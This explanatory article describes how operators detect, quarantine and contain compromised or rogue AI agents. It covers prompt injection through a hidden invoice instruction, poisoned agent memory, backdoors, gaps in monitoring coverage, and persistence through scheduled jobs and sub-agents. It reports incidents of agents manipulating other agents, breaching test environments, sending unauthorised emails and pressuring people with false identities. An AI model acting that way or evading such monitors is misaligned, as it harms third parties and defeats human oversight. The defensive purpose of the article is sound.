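# Quarantining a suspected compromised AI agent and redirecting its communications to a monitored sandbox

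## What it means to quarantine an AI agent

Quarantining an AI agent means cutting off a suspected compromised agent from other systems and agents while preserving its state, so that the operator can reverse the quarantine if the suspicion proves wrong. Quarantine is a form of containment, the computer security term for any measure that limits the harm of an incident already under way. The operator can also redirect the agent's messages and tool calls to a monitored sandbox, an isolated environment that responds to the agent, records its actions and lets nothing harmful out.

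Security teams have disconnected infected computers for decades, and older US federal advice on incident response discussed steering human attackers into a sandbox. AI agents made both practices more urgent in 2026. TechRadar's *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, an opinion article by a co-founder of the security firm Mitiga, counts roughly 30 disclosures by OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta between July and October of agents taking unauthorised actions during training or evaluation. About half of the incidents reached an outside party, including Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models.

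### Agents and what connects them

In this field, an agent is a language model that software runs in a loop and supplies with tools. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a report for the Australian government, breaks the loop into steps: the model plans how to make progress, acts through a tool, observes the outcome and starts again. On its own, a model only produces text. The software around it, the harness, turns some of that text into actions and feeds the results back as new input. (Reid and colleagues call the software that supplies tools and memory the scaffold, but "harness" commonly covers both.) Quarantine depends on this arrangement, because a model can take no new actions if its harness carries out none of its requests.

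A tool is any function that the harness lets the model call, such as searching a mailbox, running code or transferring money. Many tools belong to another system, which requires a credential, usually a password, key or token, as proof that the caller may use them. A bank can check that a token is valid, but not whether the agent using it is still doing its job.

A model keeps nothing from one run to the next, so the harness saves notes in files or a database and puts them back into the model's input later. Agents that read and write the same store share a memory. They may also send each other messages or tasks. Reid and colleagues count shared memory, messages and tasks as links, and call any arrangement in which agents can affect what each other does or knows a multi-agent system. Two agents can form such a system by editing the same file, even if they never exchange a message. When Reid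 and colleagues consulted companies in mid-2026, they had not yet seen any company deliberately connect agents across several business functions, but agents working for different employees could already interact through shared documents, calendars and code.

In an invented example, somewhat more advanced than what those companies were doing, a company uses four agents to pay its suppliers. Reader opens incoming invoices and writes what it finds to a shared memory. Planner reads that memory and assigns work from it. Payments, the only agent with bank credentials, sends the money, and Records updates the ledger. Reader then opens an invoice containing instructions that a person looking at the page would not see. The instructions are to record that the supplier has changed banks and to file the new account number as confirmed. Reader does so in the shared memory. If nothing stops the process,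 Planner will find a bill due and a confirmed account, Payments will send the money to that account, and Records will enter the payment as routine. Reader is the only agent that has read the attacker's instructions, but it has no access to the bank.

### How an agent becomes compromised

An agent is compromised when its actions no longer serve its operator's instructions, whether or not an attacker caused this. An attacker has about as many ways in as the agent has parts. According to the law firm Reed Smith's summary of guidance issued in May 2026 by security agencies in the United States, Australia, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom, each agent has a model, an input stream, tools, permissions, external data sources, memory and an output stream.

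In prompt injection, an attacker hides instructions in the input an agent reads, and the agent follows them. Help Net Security's *Prompt injection tags along as GenAI enters daily government use* (2026), which summarises a report by the Center for Internet Security, explains that language models do not separate instructions from other data, so a sentence in a document can steer a model just as a user's request does. The attacker can type the instructions to the model (direct injection) or place them in a web page, email or file that the model later retrieves (indirect injection), as in Reader's invoice. Training a model to resist injection helps, but not enough to rely on.

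The damage lasts longer once the agent saves what it has read. This is usually called *poisoned memory*, and it can carry an attack across sessions and into other applications. *Agents of Chaos* (2026) describes a test in which an agent named Ash consulted a stored "constitution" that someone other than its owner had filled with made-up holidays. On one of these, "Agents' Security Test Day", Ash was supposed to make other agents shut down. Ash complied. It sent a manipulative email to an agent named Flux and tried to remove people from a chat server. It also shared the document with other agents without being asked. Restarting Ash would have achieved little while the document remained in place.

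In both attacks, the trouble shows up far from where it came in, which makes the source hard for investigators to find. *Backtracking Agent Applications Security Incidents* (2026) treats prompt injection and memory poisoning as the most prevalent attacks specific to agents. It defines the source, which it calls the compromise entry point, as the call whose returned value contains the malicious data, identified by call name, source file and line number. In the example, this is the call Reader used to fetch the invoice, even if the first alarm goes off in Payments.

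An attack can also come through a tool. A model often reads a tool's description before using the tool, and the survey *Isolation as a First-Class Principle for LLM-Agent System Safety* (Jing, Hu and colleagues, 2026) points out that this text can shape the model's choices before the tool has returned anything. An update can also make a trusted tool malicious. Help Net Security reports that in July 2025, an update to Amazon's Q coding assistant added a prompt telling the agent to delete files and terminate cloud servers. Amazon issued a patch two days later.

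When an agent's credentials are stolen, the agent itself may still be working perfectly. A thief who holds Payments' token can send transfers that look exactly like Payments' own in the bank's logs. Quarantining the agent doesn't stop the thief, who can keep using the token until somebody cancels it.

A backdoored model is one that someone has tampered with so that it behaves normally until a trigger appears. Jing and colleagues cite work showing that attackers can plant such behaviour to activate later, and that corrupted training data and harmful fine-tuning (further training on a smaller set of examples) can degrade a model after its main training is over. The fault is in the model's weights, the numbers that training produces, so clearing the agent's memory does not remove it, and every other agent that runs on the same model is also suspect.

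Some agents depart from their instructions without any attacker being involved. *Sapien* (2026) mentions a web-browsing agent that met a "not found" message during a search, collected the site owner's contact details and sent unsolicited emails. *Security of OpenClaw Agents* (2026), on a widely used open-source agent, describes how this can happen more gradually. Over a long task the software has to compress the agent's history, discarding some of it, and if a wrong assumption survives, later plans, notes and tool calls build on it. More capable agents have done worse things. In tests that the UK AI Security Institute ran in July 2026, agents took unauthorised actions in the real world in 10 of 122 runs, according to Eurasia Review's *The Next AI Incident May Have No Hacker*. One tried to get malicious code into an open-source project and used false identities to press the maintainer, who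 refused. The institute had allowed internet access and disabled some safeguards to see the models' full abilities, so the figure doesn't show how often products go wrong in ordinary use.

In December 2025, OWASP, a non-profit whose rankings of software weaknesses many companies use as checklists, included "Rogue Agents" as the tenth entry in a new list of risks. In the post that launched the list, *OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications*, Sotiropoulos, Katz and Del Rosario associate the entry with "misalignment, concealment, and self-directed action", and list it separately from goal hijack, identity abuse, supply-chain tampering and memory poisoning. Their description seems to fit an agent that misbehaves without an attacker, and *Security of OpenClaw Agents* interprets it in much the same way. Other sources define the category more broadly. *Rogue agents*, a training lesson from the security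 company Snyk, includes compromised agents, and applies the term to the loss of dependable behaviour that follows a break-in, whatever the cause. *The Agent Incident Registry* (2026), which has sorted 451 incident records by the OWASP list, includes even agents operated by an adversary, and allows a single incident to have several codes.

The wider reading fits the list better, because goal hijack and memory poisoning are ways to compromise an agent, while "rogue" describes its condition afterwards. Under that reading, Reader's invoice would count as a goal hijack, and Reader would be a rogue agent from the moment it began acting outside its job. The wider reading is also more useful for deciding on quarantine, because an operator can see the agent's behaviour when an alert arrives but usually learns the cause later.

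### The official definition of a control incident

The US government instead bases its distinction on cause. On 16 October 2026, the National Security Agency (NSA), the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the country's technical standards body, issued ten voluntary practices for handling incidents while training and evaluating "super intelligence" agents. MeriTalk's *Trump Orders Agencies to Replace ‘AI’ With ‘Super Intelligence’* reports that an executive order of 29 September told agencies to write "super intelligence", or SI, in place of AI, and gave the new term the same scope.

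The practices centre on the "SI control incident", in which one or more agents take significant "uninstructed" actions that breach the operator's explicit or implied rules or safeguards for keeping the agent to its task and under human oversight. An event that stopped short of this but carried a foreseeable or imminent risk of it is a near-miss. According to The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices*, "uninstructed" means that neither the operator nor "any adversarial source" directed the agent to take the action. The National Law Review explains that actions caused by a prompt injection or a deliberately backdoored model therefore count as instructed and fall outside the definition.

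These cases are left out because a control incident is one in which the agent is the source, not the target as a system is in an ordinary cybersecurity incident. The agencies wrote mainly for organisations that test very capable agents before release, sometimes with safeguards reduced. For those organisations, existing rules already cover attacks but have no name for the new problem of an agent that breaks out unprompted. MeriTalk's *NIST Outlines AI Incident-Response Road Map* also describes a planned revision of NIST's general incident-response handbook, with one part on cybersecurity incidents involving AI and possibly a second on misuse, malfunction and other unintended actions. Until that revision exists, a company that merely uses agents has a definition that excludes the attacks it is most likely to meet. The Mitiga co-founder writing in TechRadar fairly calls this the document's first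 blind spot.

A more practical weakness is that an operator may be unable to apply the definition to a live alert. Suppose the company's bank holds a transfer at 9.40 am because Payments has tried to send £48,000 to an account nobody recognises. No one knows about the invoice yet. The cause could be hidden instructions, a poisoned entry in the shared memory, a thief using Payments' token or a backdoor in the model, or Planner might have confused two suppliers. The bank would see the same transfer in each case. Whether this is a control incident depends on the cause, which the company may need days to find.

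If the investigators find the invoice, the event no longer fits the official category, because an adversary directed the agent. If they find nothing, they cannot be sure the agent acted unprompted, because they may have missed a line of text among thousands of documents.

Some cases stay unclear even with all the evidence. In Snyk's lesson, a fictional agent called Indexer reads what looks like an ordinary internal memo about search quality. The memo contains no orders, only suggestions that broad coverage is good and that readers' clicks show what has value. Indexer gradually reinterprets its job until security warnings vanish from the company's search results, and it is unclear whether the memo's author directed that. A run can also include both instructed and uninstructed actions. If the invoice contained an instruction to file a new account number, and Reader filed it and then deleted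 the old one on its own because the two conflicted, only the filing was instructed.

The definition is still useful for classifying and reporting incidents. Eurasia Review notes that different causes may call for different investigations, and a laboratory that wants to learn how often its models break bounds unprompted has to separate those cases from attacks. But the definition is a poor trigger for quarantine, because the agencies' own response steps suit an agent under an attacker's influence just as well. Those steps include keeping tamper-resistant logs, shutting down affected runs automatically, pausing similar agents and revoking credentials. The cause matters more for deciding how far the response has to reach. If a token was stolen, the response has to cover every system that accepts it. For a poisoned memory, it has to cover every agent that reads that memory, and for a backdoor,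 every agent on the same model.

### What separates quarantine from related measures

Security writing often confuses quarantine with several similar measures. One of these, preventive sandboxing, differs from quarantine mainly in timing. NVIDIA's *Practical Security Guidance for Sandboxing Agentic Workflows and Managing Execution Risk*, from January 2026, recommends that coding agents run from the start without access to arbitrary websites and without the ability to write files outside their workspace or change configuration files anywhere. These limits apply even when nobody suspects the agent. Reid and colleagues would call them prevention controls, which act before a failure, whereas quarantine is a recovery control, which acts once a failure is under way. A preventive sandbox also has to leave the agent the permissions its job requires, while quarantine removes even those. Reader's sandbox,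 for example, must let it open invoices and write to the shared memory, and the attack required only those permissions.

Shutdown ends the agent's run quickly and is often the right choice, but it can destroy evidence. The text in the model's input, unfinished tool calls and unsaved notes may all vanish with the process. Snyk therefore calls for a full capture at the moment of quarantine, including the input, recent tool calls, memory contents and a map of which other agents depend on this one. The TechRadar article also warns that killing a process is not enough if its tokens remain valid.

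Revoking credentials is one part of isolation. It blocks all access that requires the cancelled credential, both for the agent and for anyone who has stolen it. Channels that need no credential stay open, such as a message queue inside the harness or a folder that any program on the same machine can write to. Isolating the machine may not be enough either. ExecutiveGov's *NIST Identifies AI Incident Response and Security Gaps* reports that participants in a May 2026 NIST workshop concluded that isolating a single host may not stop a compromised agent, since it can reach many tools and connected services. In their report, the participants call for more work on containment by authorisation, in which responders cut off what the agent may do wherever it runs.

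Rollback reverses the effects of an agent's actions without changing the agent itself. The operator restores the ledger, deletes the false account number and tries to recall the payment, though some effects cannot be undone. If Reader is still connected, it may file the number again, so rollback normally has to follow isolation. Jing and colleagues observe that undoing a compromise is much harder when agents share memory and have many connections than when an agent works alone.

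Redirection lets the agent keep sending messages and tool calls, but the operator routes them to substitutes for the real systems. Payments' next transfer, for example, goes to an imitation bank that confirms it without moving any money. The operator does this to learn what the agent, or whoever is steering it, will do next. Redirection can take place inside a quarantine, provided that every real channel is closed. If Payments can still email suppliers, the company is monitoring the agent but has not quarantined it.

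Two borderline cases help define quarantine. In the first, the operator pauses Payments at 9.45. The harness stops calling the model, and the run's state is saved on disk, so the operator could resume it with one click. But earlier that morning, Payments had used the bank's own scheduler to book a second transfer for noon, and that transfer goes through even though the model has made no decisions since 9.45. The pause worked as intended, yet few people would say that the company had cut Payments off, because an order the agent gave with its own authority was still in force. The agencies' practices treat such leftovers as persistence, a security term for anything that keeps an intruder's access or activity alive after the intruder seems to be gone. An agent with a live scheduled job is paused but not yet in quarantine. To quarantine it, the operator must also cancel the jobs, subscriptions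 and helper programs that act on its behalf.

In the second case the operator does all of this to Reader, which now has no model to call, no tools, no valid credentials and no scheduled jobs. Reader is in quarantine because nothing it does can reach anyone. But the false account number is still in the shared memory, marked as confirmed, and at ten o'clock Planner reads it and assigns a payment. The incident continues through Planner, even though nobody has tampered with it. The account number is tainted, meaning it derives from a compromised agent's output, and so is the payment task that Planner builds on it. Quarantine describes only the state of one agent. To contain the incident, the operator also has to deal with what Reader left behind, including the account number and the payment task.

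The two cases differ in what carries out the harm. The bank's scheduler executes Payments' order under Payments' authority, whereas the memory entry does nothing until another agent reads it and uses its own permissions to act on it. But if the harness automatically runs every task it finds in the shared memory, without an agent reading it first, an entry there is effectively a scheduled job, and the operator should cancel it before calling Reader quarantined.

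## When suspicion is strong enough to act

When the bank holds Payments' £48,000 transfer at 9.40 am, the company doesn't yet know whether the agent is compromised. If it waits to find out, more transfers may go through. If it quarantines Payments at once and the new account turns out to be genuine, it will have paid its suppliers late unnecessarily. The company has to act on the probability that Payments is compromised, which depends on how reliable the alert is and how rare compromised agents are. How high that probability must be to justify quarantine depends on how much harm each mistake would do.

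### Signals that put an agent under suspicion

The most general signal is an action outside the agent's task. To recognise one, the operator needs a written definition of the task. The Vanguard USA reports that the official practices of October 2026 call for operators to define each agent's security boundaries and permitted actions. If Reader tried to change user permissions, a simple rule would flag it. Broadening the definition reduces false alarms when the work changes, but lets more attacks through. Long tasks are harder to judge because every step may look reasonable while the agent drifts away from its job. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes how the company paused internal access to a model trained for long tasks after seeing failures that its pre-release tests had missed. Before restoring limited access, it added monitoring of trajectories,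 the full sequences of an agent's steps.

An unusual destination is easier to check, because the operator can compare each account number, email domain or web address with a list of approved ones. A destination that isn't on the list may still be legitimate, since companies take on new suppliers. The check will also miss an attacker who can receive stolen data through an approved contact.

Decoys give stronger evidence. A decoy is a tool, file or credential that no legitimate task requires. Security teams call it a canary when its only purpose is to raise an alarm when touched. The official practices suggest placing canaries where they would reveal agents that have gained access outside their bounds. An agent that uses one has probably left its task. An untouched canary is much weaker evidence that an agent is safe, because the agent may be doing harm elsewhere.

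Other agents can also report a suspect, but such reports are only as trustworthy as their senders. Ash, the agent in *Agents of Chaos* that followed a planted "constitution", sent another agent a manipulative email, and a compromised agent could just as well send a false accusation. A single accusation is a reason to check the logs before doing anything else. (Some detectors look at the pattern of messages between agents instead of relying on what any one of them reports.)

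Outside parties such as the bank can see effects that the operator cannot, and The National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script* (2026) lists channels for receiving their reports among the official preparations. But operators may not hear quickly. TechRadar reports that a made-up tip one of Anthropic's models sent to the Philadelphia police went undetected for 72 days, and that Google took about four months to confirm that Gemini had breached three companies.

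A signal's value also depends on who wrote the record behind it. TechRadar advises companies to treat an agent's account of itself as a claim and to rely on the logs of the systems it acts on. For example, Payments might report a routine payment to a known supplier while the bank's log shows an unfamiliar account. The article criticises the official practices for listing the model, harness, host and network as layers to monitor but omitting identity records, such as the use of tokens. According to ExecutiveGov, participants in NIST's May workshop worried instead that conventional monitoring, including identity monitoring, may miss prompt injection and changes in a model's behaviour. An operator needs records from both the harness and the systems the agent acts on, because the bank's log shows where the money was going but only the harness has the text that led the agent to send it there.

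### AgentShield

Rassul and Rashid (2026), in *AgentShield*, built decoys and an approved list into a detector for indirect prompt injection. It ignores the text an agent reads and checks each tool call before the tool runs, in three layers:

- Three fake tools sit among the agent's real ones. They have names such as "exfiltrate_data_to_attacker_server", which no healthy agent should choose, and a call to one returns an error and raises an alarm.
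- Five fake credentials, including an administrator's password and a key to an outside service, sit in the agent's environment. A monitor looks for them in every outgoing call.
- A parameter validator compares the values in each call with an approved list, so that a bank transfer, for example, can only go to a known account.

Together the layers add less than 50 milliseconds to a tool call, or under 1%, and need no extra calls to a model.

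Rassul and Rashid tested the system on AgentDojo, a benchmark that simulates banking, messaging, travel and office work. They used four models that were already old by 2026: GPT-4o-mini, GPT-5-mini, Llama 3.3 70B and DeepSeek-V3. In the main test, they ran 128 attack prompts in each of the four settings, for a total of 512 runs per model. The prompts were in English, Kurdish, Arabic and a mixture of English and Kurdish.

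AgentShield raised an alarm on only 25.8% to 36.5% of the attempts, depending on the model, because the models refused most of the attacks, which left nothing to detect. Of the attacks that the agent obeyed, AgentShield caught 117 of 129 on GPT-4o-mini (90.7%) and all 125 on GPT-5-mini. These counts are hard to reconcile with the attack success rates reported elsewhere in the paper, which are 10% and 0% for the same two models. Over 512 runs, those rates would mean about 51 successful attacks on GPT-4o-mini and none on GPT-5-mini. The 90.7% and 100% detection rates are therefore uncertain.

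Another 48 prompts simulated attackers who knew some or all of the details of the defence. Rassul and Rashid ran each prompt in three languages, three times per model. GPT-4o-mini followed the attacker's instructions in 43 of 429 runs, and AgentShield caught all 43. GPT-5-mini never followed them, so the paper's claim of zero evasions on commercial models is based only on GPT-4o-mini. On the two open models, AgentShield missed 7 of 41 successful attacks because of two gaps that Rassul and Rashid think can be fixed.

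In a test for false alarms, AgentDojo's 97 ordinary tasks were run five times each on GPT-4o-mini, and none of the 485 runs set off an alarm. The reported upper limit on the true false-alarm rate is 0.79%. The rate could be higher, because repeating a task five times gives less information than running five different tasks, and the other three models have not yet been tested for false alarms.

The decoys contributed less to detection than the paper's emphasis on deception suggests. In its results, the parameter validator fired more often than the fake tools on every model, including 120 times against 15 on GPT-4o-mini. The fake credentials caught attempts to steal credentials but played no part in the standard tests, where agents had no files to browse. Most of the protection came from an approved list, which each company has to write and keep up to date.

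AgentShield would probably have missed Reader's mistake, because Reader used a permitted tool to write an ordinary-looking entry. It would have flagged Payments' transfer to an unknown account, but only if the approved list came from somewhere the agents could not edit. The shared memory listed the attacker's account as confirmed, so a validator that took its list from there would not have flagged the transfer.

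Detectors that read text instead of behaviour have other problems. Rassul and Rashid tested two of them on 284 attacks and 177 harmless prompts. A classifier from the company ProtectAI flagged 2.1% of the harmless English prompts, 75% of the Arabic ones and 97.5% of the Kurdish ones. Meta's Prompt-Guard-2 raised no false alarms, but it caught only about 1% of the attacks.

### Gaps in monitoring coverage

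Detection rates apply only to activity that a detector receives. For *Red-Teaming OpenAI's Internal Agent Monitoring Systems*, Rein and Kaufman (2026) took an unusually close look at how much agent activity OpenAI monitored and whether agents could subvert the monitoring. One works for METR, an independent evaluator of AI models, and the other for Redwood Research, a safety research group. From 21 July to 11 August, they had access to OpenAI's code, its monitors' configuration and about a dozen of its staff.

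*Red Team Finds Gaps in OpenAI's Agent Monitoring* (Cross, 2026) reports that 99.2% of internal traffic from Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, was eligible for monitoring. For agents that reached models at least as strong as GPT-5.5 through another internal route, the estimate was 75% to 94%, with substantial uncertainty in both directions. If compromised sessions were spread evenly over this second group's traffic, a detector that catches 95% of the compromised sessions it examines would catch 71% to 89% of the total. It would catch fewer if compromised agents could move to unmonitored traffic, and the evaluators did find ways to avoid monitoring. CNA's *AI safety group METR finds flaws in OpenAI's internal monitoring system* mentions one that could have hidden hundreds of an agent's recent actions.

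OpenAI says it has patched every weakness that affected its production safeguards, but the evaluators have not checked the fixes. The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI’s AI monitoring system in pilot review* reports that the evaluators agreed to publish only a broad summary and let OpenAI redact sensitive material. During a three-week exercise at Anthropic, METR (2026) also found new vulnerabilities, but none severely undermined the main claims in the company's risk report.

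Entire activities can go unmonitored. The July break-in at Hugging Face began in cybersecurity evaluations where OpenAI was not running its misalignment monitors, according to Diario TI's *OpenAI* (2026). When OpenAI later ran its current monitors on a replay of the agents' recorded behaviour, the first alert came about 30 minutes after the agents had left their isolated environment. The Tribune's *OpenAI expands AI safety monitoring after agents breach restricted environments* reports that the company now monitors all internal Codex traffic and every evaluation and reinforcement learning run of models at least as capable as GPT-6 Astra.

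### How much an alert proves

Even when a detector covers everything, most of its alerts will be false if compromise is rare. Suppose a company runs 10,000 agent sessions, of which 5 are compromised. Its detector catches 95% of the compromised sessions and wrongly flags 1% of the rest. On average, the results are:

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compromised | 4.75 | 0.25 | 5 |
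| Healthy | 99.95 | 9,895.05 | 9,995 |
| Total | 104.7 | 9,895.3 | 10,000 |

If the company quarantines every flagged session, it isolates about 105 sessions, and fewer than 5 of them are compromised. The probability that a flagged session is compromised is 4.75 ÷ 104.7, or about 4.5%. That is low, but about 90 times the 0.05% probability before the alert.

Reducing false alarms would raise the share of alerts that are real far more than catching the last few attacks would. Perfect detection would raise that share only from 4.5% to 4.8%, whereas cutting the false-alarm rate from 1% to 0.1% would raise it to 32%. AgentShield's record of no false alarms in 485 runs is therefore less reassuring than it seems. If its true false-alarm rate were 0.79%, the company would still get about 79 false alarms in 10,000 sessions, and only about one alert in 18 would be real.

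A second check on the flagged sessions also helps. If it had the same error rates as the first and made its mistakes independently, it would leave between 5 and 6 sessions flagged, each with about an 82% chance of being compromised. Real checks often make the same mistakes, especially when they read the same transcript. OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) describes a system of this kind, with four automated layers ahead of the human responders. NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Reveals How It Plans To Stop AI Agents* explains that the first layer reads patterns in the model's internal activity and is set to allow some false alarms so that it misses little. OpenAI also passes on a random 5% of the activity that this layer did not flag, to find out what it misses. A model then reviews the agent's recent reasoning and tool use, and an investigating agent reconstructs the suspicious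 cases. Some of the most sensitive traffic goes straight to the reviewing model.

### The threshold for quarantine

Whether a 4.5% chance is enough depends on the stakes. Let *p* be the probability that the agent is compromised, *C* the cost of quarantining a healthy agent and *L* the loss from leaving a compromised one free. Quarantine is a mistake with probability 1 − *p*, so its expected cost is (1 − *p*)*C*. Leaving the agent alone has an expected cost of *pL*. Quarantine is the cheaper choice when

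*pL* > (1 − *p*)*C*, which rearranges to *p* > *C* / (*C* + *L*).

With *C* = $50 and *L* = $10,000, the threshold is 50 ÷ 10,050, or about 0.5%. A flagged session has a 4.5% chance of being compromised, which is well above the threshold. Quarantining all 105 flagged sessions would waste about $5,000 on healthy agents and prevent up to $47,500 in losses. The chance is far below the threshold for an unflagged session or one picked at random.

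Reversible quarantine needs less evidence than shutdown because a mistake costs less. Suppose wrongly shutting an agent down costs $2,000 because its unfinished work is lost and someone has to rebuild its state. With *L* at $10,000, the threshold rises to 2,000 ÷ 12,000, or about 17%, and the same alert no longer justifies acting. Acting on that alert makes sense only while a mistake costs less than about $475. An operator can act on weaker suspicions if it makes quarantine cheaper to undo, for instance by saving the agent's state and keeping a replacement ready.

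Saul (2026), who manages Amazon Web Services' incident response team for customers, recommends drawing up a containment decision tree before any incident. It should cover what the company can isolate without breaking production and what it would lose by doing nothing, which correspond roughly to *C* and *L*.

*L* is usually the harder number to estimate. If *L* were $1,000 in the example, the threshold would be 4.8% and the alert would fall just short of it. At $1 million the threshold would be 0.005%, below the 0.05% chance for a session picked at random, so the company should quarantine every session without waiting for an alert. In practice, that would mean the agent has more power than the company can safely give it. An agent's own permissions are also a poor guide to *L*. Reader has no access to the bank, but its false entry could cost the company £48,000 through Payments. *L* should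 include only the harm that quarantine can still prevent, which shrinks every minute after an alert.

### False alarms provoked on purpose

The rule also assumes that false alarms happen by chance, but an attacker may want to cause them. If the company quarantines agents automatically, anyone who can set off the detector can halt the company's invoice processing without hijacking anything.

An attacker can most easily get an agent quarantined when the detector reads text. They could send an invoice with a crude injection that Reader ignores but the detector flags. With the ProtectAI classifier, a harmless invoice in Kurdish would probably be enough. A detector that watches behaviour is harder to set off, since the agent has to do something suspicious first, but it is still possible. Rassul and Rashid tried prompts telling agents that one of the fake tools was a trap they should avoid, and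 across the four models the agents still called the fake tools 87 times. They were testing whether attackers could escape detection, but those 87 calls would be successes for an attacker who wanted the agent taken out of service.

Under such an attack, *C* changes from $50 to the cost of an outage that the attacker can repeat at will, possibly across every agent that reads incoming mail. When the only evidence is the incoming text, the company can hold back the document and leave Reader running. It can reserve automatic quarantine for the agent's own actions, especially when two independent records show them.

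### Automatic release and human review

Computer scientists worked on the same trade-off two decades ago for computers suspected of carrying a worm, a program that copies itself from machine to machine. In January 2003 the Slammer worm infected more than 90% of vulnerable computers within 10 minutes, too fast for people to respond. Software could isolate machines quickly enough, but detectors for unknown worms raised many false alarms, so healthy computers would have stayed cut off until somebody had time to inspect them.

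*Worm Propagation Modeling and Analysis under Dynamic Quarantine Defense* (Zou, Gong and Towsley, 2003) proposes isolating a machine as soon as it looks suspicious and releasing it automatically after a short time, even if nobody has inspected it. If it looks suspicious again, the system isolates it again. The principle, "assume guilty before proven innocent", comes from the control of diseases such as SARS. Where possible, the system blocks only the suspicious type of traffic. Because a false alarm isolates a healthy machine only briefly, the operator can make the detector more sensitive and catch more infected machines sooner.

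In their model, an infected machine runs free for an average time of 1/λ₁ before the detector catches it, and then spends a fixed time *T* in quarantine. The share of infected machines in quarantine at any moment is therefore about

*p*₁ = λ₁*T* / (1 + λ₁*T*).

The same formula, with the false-alarm rate λ₂ in place of λ₁, gives *p*₂, the share of healthy machines in quarantine. A worm spreads only when an infected machine reaches a healthy one and neither is in quarantine, so quarantine multiplies its rate of spread by (1 − *p*₁)(1 − *p*₂).

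Zou and colleagues simulated a worm like Slammer among 75,000 vulnerable machines, 10 of them infected at the start. The detector took an average of 5 seconds to catch an infected machine, each quarantine lasted 10 seconds, and a healthy machine triggered about two false alarms a day. An infected machine thus spent about two-thirds of its time in quarantine, while a healthy one lost only about 20 seconds a day. By the model's equations, quarantine would cut the worm's rate of spread to about a third, so infecting half the machines would take a little over six minutes instead of about two.

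The worm still reached almost every machine in that simulation because nobody was cleaning the infected ones. When Zou and colleagues added cleaning to the model, quarantine also raised the number of vulnerable machines a worm needs to cause a major outbreak, so a worm that would have spread widely could die out.

Automatic release suits agents less well. A worm does its damage by spreading over many contacts, so isolating each infected machine for two-thirds of the time helps a lot, but Payments could send £48,000 in the remaining third. A timer also doesn't remove a false entry from an agent's memory, so the agent may leave quarantine and carry on as before. Timed release makes more sense for permissions that can do little harm. The company could let Payments read the ledger again after ten minutes but keep its access to the bank closed until someone reviews the case.

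Some commercial products require a person to decide whether to quarantine an agent. MuleSoft's *Detect and Contain Rogue Agents*, the manual for a gateway that agents use to reach their models, describes one policy that flags suspicious behaviour and another that blocks an agent. The built-in detectors look for leaks of personal data, attempts to gain extra privileges and prompt injection. Nothing happens to a flagged agent until an administrator reviews its history and either quarantines it or clears the flags.

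Having a person review each alarm before quarantine keeps false alarms from interrupting legitimate work, and makes deliberately triggering alarms less useful to an attacker. But the agent keeps running until the review is done. In the example, each flagged session carries an expected loss of about $450, and at ten minutes per review, one person would need more than 17 hours to review all 105 sessions. MuleSoft advertises that an administrator can undo a mistaken quarantine in seconds, which is a good reason to quarantine first and review afterwards. Reviewing first makes more sense when even a short interruption would do significant harm, such as when an agent is partway through a task that it cannot safely resume.

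## Cutting a single agent off from models, tools and credentials

To quarantine an agent, a company has to close every channel through which the agent can act, including those that keep working after the model has stopped. The table lists eight channels, including sub-agents, which are agents that another agent starts to do part of its work.

| Channel | What cuts it | What stays open | Can the operator undo the cut? |
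|---|---|---|---|
| Model inference (running the model to get output) | The software that runs the model, or a gateway in front of it, refuses the agent's requests | Programs and tool calls already under way; any other model the agent can reach | Yes |
| Tool calls | The harness or a permission check refuses each call | Calls that a tool has already accepted; access that bypasses the check | Yes |
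| Network | A firewall or gateway blocks the machine's traffic | Local files and programs; other machines working for the agent | Yes, but broken connections may lose unfinished work |
| Credentials | The issuer cancels them, or the receiving service rejects them | Channels that need no credential; some tokens until they expire | A suspended account, yes; a cancelled key usually needs replacing |
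| Messages | The message system stops taking messages from the agent and delivering to it | Messages that others have already received; shared files | Yes |
| Memory | The store removes the agent's permission to read and write | Entries the agent has already written | Yes |
| Scheduled jobs | Whoever runs the scheduler suspends or deletes them | Runs that have already started; jobs nobody knows about | Yes, if the operator saved the settings |
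| Sub-agents | The operator makes all the same cuts for each one | Sub-agents missing from the records | Yes, if the operator saved their state |

Cutting off the model is the most effective single measure, because the agent can't make new decisions without one. But the agent may be able to get model output elsewhere. NIST, NSA and CISA's *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (October 2026) advises operators to watch for channels through which an agent could copy a model's weights or run a model unmonitored. For example, a coding agent with a key to an outside model service could write a script that uses that service to continue the agent's work.

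Whether the company can stop a tool depends on where the tool runs. If it runs inside the harness, stopping the harness normally stops the tool too. If it runs on somebody else's computers, the company may be too late to stop it. For example, once the bank has accepted a transfer from Payments, the company can only ask the bank to cancel it.

The company needs to block messages both to and from Reader. If it blocks only what Reader sends, an attacker can keep emailing Reader instructions, which will be waiting when Reader starts again.

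Scheduled jobs and sub-agents are the easiest to miss because the agent may have created them. NIST, NSA and CISA recommend identifying potential persistence mechanisms in advance and, where possible, using single-use infrastructure, which the operator discards after a task. Discarding it also destroys anything the agent left there, so investigators need a copy first.

### OpenAI's Control Room

OpenAI's *Control Room* describes a central service, announced on 9 November 2026, that tracks every internal research job that uses a model and can stop or pause a job's model output.

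The system has three parts. The workload is the job's code, which might run a training experiment, an evaluation or a data-processing task. The inference engine runs the model and produces its output. The Control Room service keeps track of which jobs may continue. ETV Bharat's *OpenAI Develops AI Kill Switch For Rogue Models* (2026) sets out the sequence:

1. A researcher starts a job. Its code registers with Control Room, links the job to an approved safety case and receives a job identifier.
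2. When the job needs model output, it sends a request with that identifier to an inference engine.
3. The engine checks with Control Room that the job still has permission. If it does, the engine runs the model and returns the output.
4. A person or a monitoring system orders a stop, and Control Room marks the identifier as stopped.
5. The job's code is still running and sends another request. The engine checks again, Control Room denies permission and the engine refuses the request.

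A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, about a system's risks. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published in September, says the company is still working towards full safety cases and that it is difficult to make them as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power. A job with an approved safety case may therefore have had a much less demanding review than the term suggests.

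According to CIOL's *OpenAI Builds 35-Second Kill Switch for Risky AI Research*, a stop order applies to every model and engine working under the same identifier, so a single order can stop a job that uses several models.

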